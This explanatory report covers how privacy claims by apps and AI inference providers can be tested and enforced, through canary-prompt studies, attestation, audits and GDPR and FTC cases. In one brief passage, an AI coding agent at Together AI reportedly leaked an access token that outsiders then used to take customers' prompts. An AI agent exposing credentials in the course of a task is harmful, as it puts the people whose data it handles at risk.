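App stores show a label that lists the data each app collects, and the developers fill it in themselves. Researchers check these labels by running many apps and comparing the data each app sends with the data listed on its label.

In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) put 18 pieces of known data on test phones, opened 1,687 iPhone apps from the German App Store, and searched the apps' traffic for that data. At least 276 of the apps (16%) sent data that their privacy labels didn't mention. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers didn't create accounts or press any buttons in these apps.

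For *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (2024), Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues built a system to operate almost 5,000 Android apps automatically and found that 81% misrepresented what they collected or shared. Code from outside companies was the most common cause, but in 41% of cases they traced a discrepancy to the app's own code. Because they used the apps much more thoroughly than the team that studied Apple apps, and applied Google's rules instead of Apple's, the higher rate doesn't show that Android developers are five times less honest.

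Written policies haven't been much more reliable. In 2019 Huckvale, Torous and Larsen captured the network traffic of 36 popular apps for depression and for quitting smoking. Only 12 of the 28 apps that sent data to Google disclosed it, and only six of the 12 that sent data to Facebook did.

An accurate label can also mislead people about AI products. Apple counts data as "collected" only if the developer or its partners can access it for longer than needed to answer the request. A journal app that sends every note to a cloud model under zero data retention (ZDR) could therefore truthfully carry the label "Data Not Collected". A capture of the app's network traffic would show that data leaves the phone, which users could miss if they relied on the label.

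### Two million planted secrets

Captured traffic shows only the first server a note reaches. To find out what happens after that, Moore and the research team at Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained web links, passwords or keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, that appeared in no other prompt. The keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts that logged every use. When a person or program tried a link, password or key, the team knew which prompt it came from, which model and gateway had handled that prompt, and which privacy setting it had carried, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

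The team also traced the companies a request passes through, using what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard tool that lists the machines between two computers on the internet. The team put the address of an image on a Dragos server in each prompt, so Dragos could see the address of any system that fetched the image, and when. The team also sent slightly faulty requests. Each company on the route wrapped the next one's error message in its own, so the nested messages showed which companies had handled the request. Of about 2,000 routes, several hundred included a system that Dragos couldn't identify.

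The most serious finding was that intruders were stealing prompts from three providers, starting with one in mid-July. In the largest case, the intruder took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 AWS keys. The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so Dragos concluded that the intruder was copying requests as they arrived. If so, the theft happened before any retention setting could take effect.

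At the other two providers, some of the stolen prompts carried a ZDR flag. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, quotes Moore: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The same providers were handling real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the intruders almost certainly copied too.

The intruders tried some of the keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create user accounts so they could get back in later. The same intruder apparently carried out two of the breaches, because secrets from both providers turned up together on one rented server.

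On an open marketplace for inference, requests go to the cheapest seller. Some sellers set very low prices and used ordinary request logging to collect the prompts they received, so they could read them without breaking into any system. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand to log in to Dragos's test servers as an administrator. A gateway was also sending some of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers. The gateway's operator told Dragos that this has stopped.

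In the third finding, a Chinese AI developer's systems opened the links in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent its models from July to October. The share was about two thirds among prompts marked ZDR or "no data collection". The systems also opened links when Dragos reached the models through American companies. One link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a workplace messaging app, 24 days after Dragos sent it, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

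### How the companies responded

OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the ZDR label from 125 endpoints. It has since begun adapting Dragos's method so it can keep testing, and it is also checking whether providers forward requests to anyone else. Endpoints that lost the label must pass a review to get it back.

Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has named its three providers, and they may not be the same three. According to Miller, OpenRouter apparently removed AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but the source is a post on X. Besides Phala, two companies that OpenRouter still lists as having published notices have described incidents of their own. *Dragos*, a German news report (Cornelißen, 2026), summarises them. At Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token, which someone used to download stored samples of customers' prompts and search them for passwords.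 At Novita, a routing error passed some requests on to the Chinese developer MiniMax, where third parties may have read or stored them.

Reuters reported on 26 November that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data despite their privacy settings, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Two days earlier, MiniMax had attributed the opened links to its security monitoring. MiniMax said the monitoring recorded only links and network addresses, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). In the requests it checked, MiniMax found no sign that anything else had reached third parties.

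That explanation fits the automatic visits and may also fit the link on Feishu. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of that link, and concluded that whoever posted it had read a stored copy of the whole prompt. But that person could also have found the full link in a security log. The incident proves that somebody kept the link for 24 days, which is hard to reconcile with zero retention, but it doesn't prove that anyone kept the text around it.

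A long delay before a link is opened is useful evidence that the link was stored. The Korean news report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) describes test links that someone or something opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them. A program that opens a link within a second may have been working from memory, but one that opens it after five days must have found it in storage.

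Moore recommends that developers choose the providers behind a gateway instead of accepting its default selection, and check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. On OpenRouter, a developer can restrict requests to zero data retention (ZDR) endpoints and exclude providers that may store data. Opting out of training in the account settings gives weaker protection, because it still allows providers that store prompts without training on them.

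### The limits of the Dragos study

The two million prompts weren't a random sample of what people send to AI services, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of all prompts gets stolen. The choice of bait also limited which thieves the test could detect. Dragos planted passwords and cloud keys, which attract thieves who want computing power or access to company networks. Someone who collects diary entries for blackmail or to train a model would have ignored them.

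An opened link doesn't prove that a person read the prompt either, because some services open links as part of their normal work, for example to search the web. A stranger trying a password by hand is much clearer evidence. Cornelißen reports that a large US provider opened a link more than two months after Dragos had sent it in a single request to the provider's search function. The provider evidently stored the link, but whether it broke a promise depends on its terms for that function.

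Dragos withholds the providers' names, so customers can't tell from its results which ones to avoid, and other researchers can't easily repeat the test on them. But the main finding also has support from other companies. OpenRouter investigated and acted, and Phala and Together AI have confirmed that outsiders gained access to customers' prompts.

### What it means when no canary is used

Suppose the journal company plants 300 canaries of its own and nobody uses any of them. If the true rate of use were 1%, the chance of 300 unused canaries in a row would be:

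0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Any higher rate would make that outcome even less likely, so the company can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of unused canaries, so with 3,000 of them it falls to 0.1%.

If the app handles 100,000 requests a day, a rate below 1% could still let almost 1,000 of them fall into the wrong hands. The rate also covers only cases where someone uses the planted password and sets off an alarm. Many people who read a prompt never try the password in it, and a thief who recognises it as a canary won't use it.

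Suppose that someone reads 1% of prompts, and that one reading in ten triggers the canary. Each canary then has a 0.1% chance of being triggered, and with 2,000 of them the chance of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

With only 300 canaries, the chance would be 26%. The company would probably hear nothing, although strangers were reading one prompt in a hundred.

These calculations assume that the risk is the same for every prompt, but the intruder in Dragos's largest case took everything for short periods and nothing in between. When theft comes in bursts, timing matters more than the number of canaries, and sending a few every day works better than one big annual test. If a thief copies all requests on three days out of 100 and tries one stolen key in ten, a company that sends all 300 canaries on a single day has a 3% chance of picking one of those days. If it sends three a day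 for 100 days, the thief gets nine, and the chance that at least one is used is about 61% (1 − 0.9⁹).

Canaries can't reveal that data has been stored until somebody uses it. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the AI service 302.ai had left more than 144,000 chat logs, some with personal information, in storage that outsiders could open. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious visitor found the logs, so canaries in them might not have revealed the exposure.

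Prompts can also be valuable to people who have no interest in passwords. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes grey-market gateways that resell access to well-known models. Their operators see all the prompts and can sell them to developers who want to train a model to imitate another one. Such a developer could train on the depression note without triggering an alarm.

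A tester also has to rule out leaks from its own systems. If the journal company's crash reports contain the canary, an intruder who gets into them would set it off, and the company would blame its provider. To catch this, the company can also create secrets that it stores in its own systems but never sends to the provider. If one of those is set off, the leak came from the company's systems.

### Rebuilding the app and checking the server

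If the journal app's source code is public, a developer can search it for every place where the app sends data. This is the only test here that can find code that runs rarely, such as a function that uploads entries for one country or after a certain date. Reading the code is slow, and it helps only if the app in the store is built from that same code.

To check that a released app matches its published source code, a developer needs a reproducible build, which the messaging app Signal has offered for its Android version since 2016. This check is much harder on iPhones because Apple encrypts apps in its store, and extracting one for comparison usually requires a phone with its protections removed. If the rebuilt app differs from the released one, the developer has to examine each difference, because a different date inside the file is harmless but an extra web address needs an explanation.

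The app's source code doesn't show what the server does with a note, so a tester needs attestation to check that. In the basic method Miller describes, the tester obtains the evidence that the hardware signs, then looks for anything the machine's operator could change without changing that evidence, such as a startup script outside the measurement or an unprotected control function. Public logs preserve old evidence, so a researcher can also find out later which software ran on the day of a breach.

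Developers of an app should also test what it does when the check fails, by giving it a wrong measurement on purpose and watching the traffic. If the app sends the note anyway, the check isn't protecting the note. Users can't see this for themselves, because an app that ignores a failed check looks the same as one whose check succeeded.

Few people test these claims. Apple pays researchers who report flaws in Private Cloud Compute, but Miller knows of no similar programme for specialist providers like NEAR AI and Phala.

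### Reading an audit report

Companies that won't let outsiders test their systems often point to an audit. A SOC 3 report, the public kind, contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls (its procedures and technical safeguards) but not the tests and results listed in a longer SOC 2 report.

Apple's report of 25 June 2026 on Private Cloud Compute shows why a report's scope matters. Apple's managers assert that the controls for preparing new servers were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) agrees. Before a server can receive requests, it needs a certificate, which people from three separate Apple teams must take part in issuing. Each server must first pass five checks meant to confirm that its hardware is genuine and that it arrived unchanged from the factory.

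This is useful evidence about the risk of a rigged server with a valid certificate, which outsiders can't check for themselves.

EY's report covers little of what happens to a note afterwards. In an appendix, Apple describes its rule on deleting requests, but the controls that EY examined concern how servers are prepared. EY gives no opinion on the "performance or integrity" of Apple's AI services. It also didn't examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres. Apple chose security, processing integrity and confidentiality from the professional standard's five categories. It left out availability and, more surprisingly, privacy.

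The opinion doesn't cover the Google servers, because its reporting period ended on 30 April, before Apple announced its move into Google's data centres on 8 June. Ordinary users also can't rely on the opinion in a dispute. The report is intended for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme, and under the notice at the front, anyone else "may not rely on the Report".

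Many companies publish less than this, and EY states the audit's limits clearly. But a journal company that advertises "independently audited AI" based on such a document would be claiming far more than the auditor does. Readers can check whose statement the auditor examined, which system it concerned, when the audit period ended and what the auditor left out.

### What users take the claims to mean

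A claim can pass every test and still mislead users. Abu-Salma, Redmiles and colleagues described an end-to-end encrypted messaging tool to 125 people for *Exploring User Mental Models of End-to-End Encrypted Communication Tools* (2018). Three quarters thought that unauthorised parties could still access the messages, and half considered text messages and landline calls at least as secure. The same confusion that led these people to underestimate strong encryption could lead others to trust weak encryption too much, for example by assuming that a chatbot company can't read chats it "encrypts at rest and in transit".

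People understand a description of data protection better when it explains the consequences for them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues tested this with an imaginary health app in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020). In one version, the phone added random noise to the user's data before sending them. In the other, the company collected the real data and added noise later. Only the first protects users from the company. When the descriptions explained what the technique meant for participants instead of how it worked, participants understood them better and were more willing to share data with the version that added noise on the phone.

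Of these studies, *Comprehension from Chaos* (2023) is the closest to confidential computing. Kacsmar, Duddu and colleagues interviewed 22 people about computing on data that stay hidden from the companies involved. Abstract definitions confused the participants, but they understood concrete examples, even without an explanation of the cryptography. The protection made them more willing to share data, but they cared most about why the company wanted it.

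None of these experiments tested the phrases "on-device AI" or "confidential computing", and 22 interviews can't show how common a misunderstanding is. A journal company could easily test its own claim by showing it to 100 customers and asking, "Could someone who works for us read your note?" If 40 of them get the answer wrong, the company needs a different sentence, even if the first one was accurate.

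### Questions for the maker of a health or journal app

A buyer doesn't need to run a proxy to learn something from the maker's answers. These questions are hard to answer with a slogan:

1. Which features work in flight mode, and does the app use the same model when it is online?
2. When I ask for a summary, which companies receive the text, including any gateway and the provider behind it?
3. Who at each of those companies can read it, and in what circumstances?
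4. What do you and they keep afterwards, including logs and backups, and what is the longest that any copy can survive?
5. If you use protected machines, does the app check them before it sends my note, and does it refuse to send anything if the check fails?
6. Who outside your company has examined the app and the server software, when did they do it, and where can I read what they found?
7. Do you plant canaries in your own traffic, and has one ever gone off?
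8. If you move a feature from the phone to a server, will you ask me before the first note goes there?

The maker of a small app may not know the answer to the second question, especially if the app uses a gateway's default settings. Without that answer, the maker can't answer the third and fourth either.

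## How regulators can check and enforce the claims

If the maker of the journal app won't say which companies receive a note, a customer can only pick another app, but a regulator can order the maker to answer and can often inspect its systems. In the European Union, a company must be able to show that it protects personal data, even if it has never advertised that it does. The United States has no general federal privacy law that covers the app, so a case there usually starts with a false claim by the company.

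### What a company must be able to show in Europe

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The journal company is the controller of its users' notes. The gateway and the model provider are normally its processors, though a provider that trains on the notes for its own purposes becomes a controller too. An authority checking the journal company's claims would rely mainly on these articles:

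| Article | What it provides | What an authority could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | The controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's basic principles, such as keeping data no longer than necessary | Deletion records, and the date of the oldest backup |
| 25 | The controller must build data protection into the product and, by default, use only the data that each purpose needs | The reason the app sends a month of entries to draw a sleep chart |
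| 28 | The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a contract that allows audits | The contracts with the gateway and the providers, and any audit results |
| 32 | Controllers and processors must provide security that suits the risk, and test it regularly | Tests of what the app does when an attestation check fails |
| 35 | The controller must assess the risks before it starts high-risk processing | The assessment, with a date before the launch |
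| 42 | Companies may have their processing certified | The certificate, and what it covers |

Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, an authority can find a breach without catching the company misusing a note. If the company promises to delete notes after 30 days and can't produce any evidence that it does, the lack of evidence is itself a breach. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice similarly held that the controller has to prove that its security was appropriate.

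Article 25 takes cost and the state of technology into account, so it doesn't require the strongest protection that exists. The journal company could fairly argue that inference on encrypted text is too slow and expensive. It would have more trouble justifying ordinary servers, because attested ones can run nearly as fast. In *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles* (2026), Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, accepts TEEs as a possible example of data protection by design and as a relevant security measure under Article 32.

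Article 35 requires anyone who processes health data on a large scale to carry out a risk assessment, so a popular journal app almost certainly needs one. The company doesn't have to publish the assessment, but if it shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the authority before launch.

Certification under Article 42 is voluntary, lasts at most three years and doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility. Europrivacy is one EU-wide scheme. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted new opinions on it in 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*.

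Under Article 58, the authorities can audit a company, order it to provide information, and demand access to the personal data and anything else they need. They can also enter its premises and examine its equipment if they follow national rules on searches. They can then ban the processing, fine the company, withdraw its certificate or order it to erase data.

The maximum fine for breaking Article 25, 28, 32 or 35 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a journal company with a turnover of €300 million, 2% is €6 million, so the maximum is €10 million. The limits double to €20 million or 4% for violating the basic principles or users' rights, and for refusing an authority access.

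European guidance on AI has so far focused on training. In a 2024 opinion, the EDPB told authorities to treat a model as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft for consultation, covers text that developers collect from the internet. Both help an authority check how a developer built its model but are less useful for finding out what happened to a user's prompt.

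### Two Italian fines

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the chatbot Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker, the American company Luka, €5 million in April 2025. Users can set up Replika as a confidant, therapist or romantic partner, so they may well share the kind of information in our note about depression.

The EDPB's *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot “Replika”* reports that when the Garante imposed the block, Luka hadn't identified a legal basis for using people's data, and its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also declared that it excluded minors, but it didn't check anyone's age, either at registration or later. A tester could have discovered this by opening an account. The Garante found that Luka had broken Article 25(1), among other provisions, and its technical tests showed that the age check Luka added later was still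 deficient.

The Garante opened a separate investigation into the model behind Replika. It asked Luka for details of its risk assessments, the types of data it had used, and any steps it had taken to anonymize the data. The fine may not be final, because the Garante's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI: Il Garante sanziona la società che gestisce il chatbot “Replika”*, carries a notice that an appeal was pending.

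A court in Rome has already annulled another Italian fine. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT, partly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. The court annulled the order on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the ruling rests almost entirely on one procedural point. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says that point was jurisdiction and that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. In cross-border cases, the authority in the country of a company's main EU office normally takes the lead. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

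Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), an essay written before the court's reasons were public, points out that this was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the launch of ChatGPT. It also describes what authorities have achieved without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI published a privacy notice, let users opt out of training and introduced an age check. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on EU users' public posts, and by September X had agreed to stop permanently.

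An order to stop processing data seems to work faster than a fine, which the company can contest for years. The EU has adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations, normally 15 months, which will apply from 2027.

### Zoom held the keys

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead. The same test applies to promises about a company's conduct and descriptions of its product.

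The FTC used this law against the video-calling company Zoom in 2020. The FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020) alleges that, from at least June 2016, Zoom told users they could protect all their meetings with end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants can decrypt them. According to the FTC, Zoom's servers in fact kept keys that could have given the company access.

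Much of the evidence came from Zoom. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) notes that Zoom had made its claim of end-to-end encryption in blog posts, in the app, on its website and in answers to customers' security questions. In April 2020 Zoom acknowledged that its service generally couldn't provide such encryption. The location of the encryption keys was enough to make the claim false, so the FTC didn't need to find an employee who had listened to a meeting. If Zoom had promised only that its staff wouldn't listen, the FTC would have needed evidence that someone did.

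Zoom had also advertised encryption with 256-bit keys while using 128-bit keys. This difference probably exposed nobody's meetings, because there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys, far too many to try. But an investigator can settle a claim about key length by looking at the software, so it is much easier to enforce than a claim of "bank-grade security". The FTC also alleged that Zoom had left recordings unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days, after saying it would move them to secure storage once the meeting ended.

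The case also covered a 2018 update in which Zoom installed a hidden web server on 3.8 million users' Macs to get around a safety prompt in Apple's Safari browser. The server remained after people deleted Zoom and could reinstall the app without their permission. The FTC said that the installation was unfair and that describing the update as minor bug fixes was deceptive. A journal app company that moved summaries from the phone to a server and wrote only "bug fixes" in the release notes could face a similar charge.

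Zoom settled, and ITPro's *FTC finalizes settlement with Zoom* reports that the order became final in 2021. The order bans further false claims about privacy and security, and requires a security programme and an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid nothing, and two of the five commissioners dissented. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that the settlement did not help affected users or small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. The majority replied that getting more would probably have taken long litigation, and that the FTC could seek large penalties if Zoom broke the order.

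### Everalbum's models and BetterHelp's email lists

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had told users it wouldn't apply facial recognition to their photos unless they switched it on. That was true only in the European Union and in Illinois, Texas and Washington, three states with laws on biometric data. Until April 2019, everyone else had facial recognition on by default and couldn't turn it off. Everalbum also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop recognition technology that it sold to businesses, although it didn't give those businesses the photos.

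The company had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it repeated this promise to at least some customers who asked, but until at least October 2019 it kept all the photos indefinitely. The investigators could therefore compare the company's emails with what was on its servers.

Under a settlement that the FTC made final in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' consent, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. Deleting whole models avoids the problem that unlearning may leave information behind. But it is a severe remedy, and would be far more disruptive for a general chatbot with millions of other users than for one photo app.

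BetterHelp, an online therapy service, is closer to the journal app. New customers filled in a questionnaire that covered topics like depression and medication, and BetterHelp promised to keep their answers private. In its 2023 complaint, the FTC alleged that BetterHelp had given customers' email addresses and some health information to Facebook, Snapchat and other companies for advertising, and that it had uploaded lists of addresses so that Facebook could show ads to those customers or find people like them.

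BetterHelp hashed the email addresses it uploaded to Facebook, but Facebook could still match them to its own users. A researcher who captured the traffic from a customer's phone couldn't have seen these uploads, because BetterHelp's staff made them from their own computers. The FTC could demand the company's records of the uploads. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for refunds, accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising, and had to ask the recipients to delete the data it had sent them.

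### Rules that add penalties and audits

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek civil penalties when a company breaks an earlier order or a specific rule, such as the Health Breach Notification Rule. It first enforced that rule in 2023, against GoodRx, which offers discounts on medicines. GoodRx had shared information about users' prescriptions with advertising companies despite promising not to, and paid a $1.5 million penalty.

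Since July 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's Health Breach Notification Rule has explicitly covered health apps outside HIPAA. An app maker must report its own unauthorised disclosures as breaches, even if no intruder is involved. The rule applies only if the app can draw health information from more than one source. A journal app that imports sleep data from a watch would probably be covered, but one that holds only typed entries might not be.

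State laws go further in some respects. Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most businesses since March 2024, and consumers and the state's attorney general can sue under it. If a user asks for deletion, the company has to delete the data from its backups too, within six months. A company that keeps yearly backups for a decade would have to change its system or destroy the key that decrypts that user's data.

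California's rules on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits took effect in January 2026. A business must assess the risks before it processes sensitive personal information, and many businesses that handle such data on a large scale also need a yearly cybersecurity audit. The largest must finish their first audit report by April 2028. Auditors must examine evidence such as documents and tests, and may not rely mainly on management's assurances. But businesses normally send the state only a certificate that they have completed the audit. The audit also covers only security, so a company can pass even if it uses well-protected notes for advertising.

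### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the investigation began that summer. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received a 50-page demand for documents. The FTC wants records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy documents. With these, it could compare what the companies did with what they told customers.

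On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name the companies. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models, and says it expects a disproportionate share of government scrutiny.

The FTC hasn't accused either company of a violation, and its questions go well beyond data protection. But they are a change from April, when King and Saade wrote that chatbot developers faced "little to no oversight" of how they handle the sensitive things users tell them. The FTC can compel documents and testimony, so it might now be able to answer Buckmaster's question about whether OpenAI trained on his drafts, if it chose to ask.

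### What an inspector could do with technical evidence

None of the cases above depended on attestation records. An authority that wanted to use them could start by ordering a company to list the measurements of all software its machines have run, with dates, and to hand over that software. It could also save the transparency log's top hash every day. This takes almost no effort and would let the authority detect if the company later showed it a different history.

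Such a log would fill a gap in orders like Zoom's. A company that releases new server software every two weeks goes through 52 versions in the two years between assessments, and an assessor who tests only the current version could miss an earlier one that copied notes for two weeks. With the log, the assessor could examine any of the 52.

Inspectors can also ask for things that companies refuse to give researchers. For example, an authority could demand the unpublished parts of Apple's Private Cloud Compute source code and agree to keep them confidential. It could also order Apple to preserve the exact tools it used to build each release, and examine any differences between a rebuilt version and the one that ran.

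Canary tests would be more informative if a regulator ran them. Moore's team couldn't tell whether the link that turned up on Feishu came from a stored prompt or a security log. A regulator with jurisdiction over the company could plant a link in a prompt through an ordinary customer account, wait for someone to open it, and then demand the storage and access records for that prompt. It could also publish the provider's name, which Dragos has withheld.

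An order that appoints a technical assessor should contain narrow questions, such as whether any server accepted a prompt between 1 March and 31 August without a valid attestation. A broad question, such as whether the security programme is adequate, is easier to evade with a long, reassuring answer. The authority also has to avoid asking for records that would weaken the protection. If it made the company log which user sent which note, it would create data that the system was designed not to keep.

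Attestation records cover only the protected machine, so an inspector also has to check the systems around it. Phala's attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside its protected machines, and an AI service's account records, payment data and crash reports are usually kept outside the protected machine too. At the journal company, an inspector would have to check the app, the gateway and the abuse alerts even if the server passed every test.

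This work requires expertise that regulators have long been short of. In a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014) wrote that European authorities lacked the capacity to monitor data processing systematically and had limited means of judging whether a system was private by design. Authorities have gained staff and powers since, and the EDPB now has a pool of outside experts they can call on. But few people anywhere can review this kind of software, and even four volunteer reviews missed the flaw in Venice's encryption.

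Authorities could share the work of examining the software. A given measurement corresponds to the same software in Dublin and Rome, so if one authority examines it, the others can use the findings after checking that users in their country are connecting to machines with that measurement.

### Whether the host of a protected machine processes the note

Suppose the journal company rents a protected machine from a cloud company that can't read the notes inside. If the cloud company is still processing personal data, it is probably a processor and legally has to secure the notes and report breaches to the journal company. Otherwise, only its contract requires it to do so.

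In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way of identifying anyone. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) build on that ruling. Under these guidelines, the question of whether data is anonymous doesn't arise for an organisation that can't access the data, has no meaningful connection to anyone who can, and isn't likely to receive the data from them.

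Under the draft, however, data that are personal for a controller are also personal for a processor, an organisation that works on the controller's behalf. In the EDPB's example, an agency analyses excerpts from a shop's customer records. Because the shop can identify the customers, the agency has a processor's duties. Without this rule, controllers could avoid the law by outsourcing the work. The answer for a cloud host therefore depends on whether running a sealed machine counts as processing the data inside on the customer's behalf.

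IMY considered a case of this kind, in which Volvo plans to send video from cameras on its trucks to a TEE run by a mobile network operator. The video can show other road users, and IMY assumes that it is personal data and that the GDPR applies to Volvo's processing in the TEE. IMY was less sure whether the operator would be a processor. The host typically would be one in many commercial TEE services, but several facts suggest otherwise here. Volvo would hold the keys and check the attestations itself, and the operator could do very little to meet a processor's duties, such as helping people exercise their rights. IMY adds that Volvo must be able to demonstrate that the operator can't access the content.

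The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body that promotes the technology, draws a firmer conclusion from this report than IMY did. It argues that the operator "cannot" be a controller and effectively "supplies compute, and nothing more". IMY wrote only about the circumstances of one project that isn't yet running. Few of the services described earlier could rely on the consortium's argument anyway. Apple, for example, decides what Private Cloud Compute does and writes its software, so it remains responsible even if none of its staff can read a note.

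A good practical reason to keep treating the host as a processor is that it has physical custody of the server, so it is the party best placed to attach an interposer to the memory or to stop someone else from doing so. The host's duties could be limited to what it controls, mainly guarding the building, keeping firmware up to date and reporting break-ins. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding to the GDPR's definition of personal data the view that data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. This would strengthen the hosts' argument against being treated as processors. The EDPB's draft of July 2026 still uses the existing definition.

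The journal company has its own duties in all of these versions. It chose to offer summaries and decided how to produce them, so it is a controller even if its staff can't open the machine. The Court of Justice held in 2018 that an organisation can be jointly responsible for processing without having access to the data. Under *EDPS v SRB*, a company collecting personal data from people must also tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify anyone. The journal company would therefore have to assess carefully whether it could leave the host out of its privacy notice.

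### Requests about data that nobody at the company can read

The GDPR gives people the right to see, correct and delete data about them. A company can't hand over a note it can't decrypt, but the journal's user usually doesn't need the company to do so, because the phone app can export, edit or erase the entries. If the server deletes each request after answering it, no data remains there to correct.

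Under Article 11, these rights mostly do not apply if the company can show that it can't identify the person, unless the person provides information that lets it do so. A company could misuse this exception by claiming that it can't read data when it just doesn't want to search. The authority can then ask for evidence for the claim, including who holds the keys and which software the servers run. A design that hides who sent each request also makes complaints harder to investigate. If a user suspects that a particular summary leaked, the company may be unable to find any record of the request that produced it.

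People mentioned in someone else's notes are in a weaker position. Suppose a user wrongly writes that Dr. Brandt prescribed the higher dose, and the model repeats this in a summary. The GDPR doesn't cover the user's private diary, but it does cover the journal company's processing. Dr. Brandt might want the company to find and correct the statement, but the company can't do that if the entries are encrypted under the user's key. To do so, it would need to be able to search every user's journal for a name.
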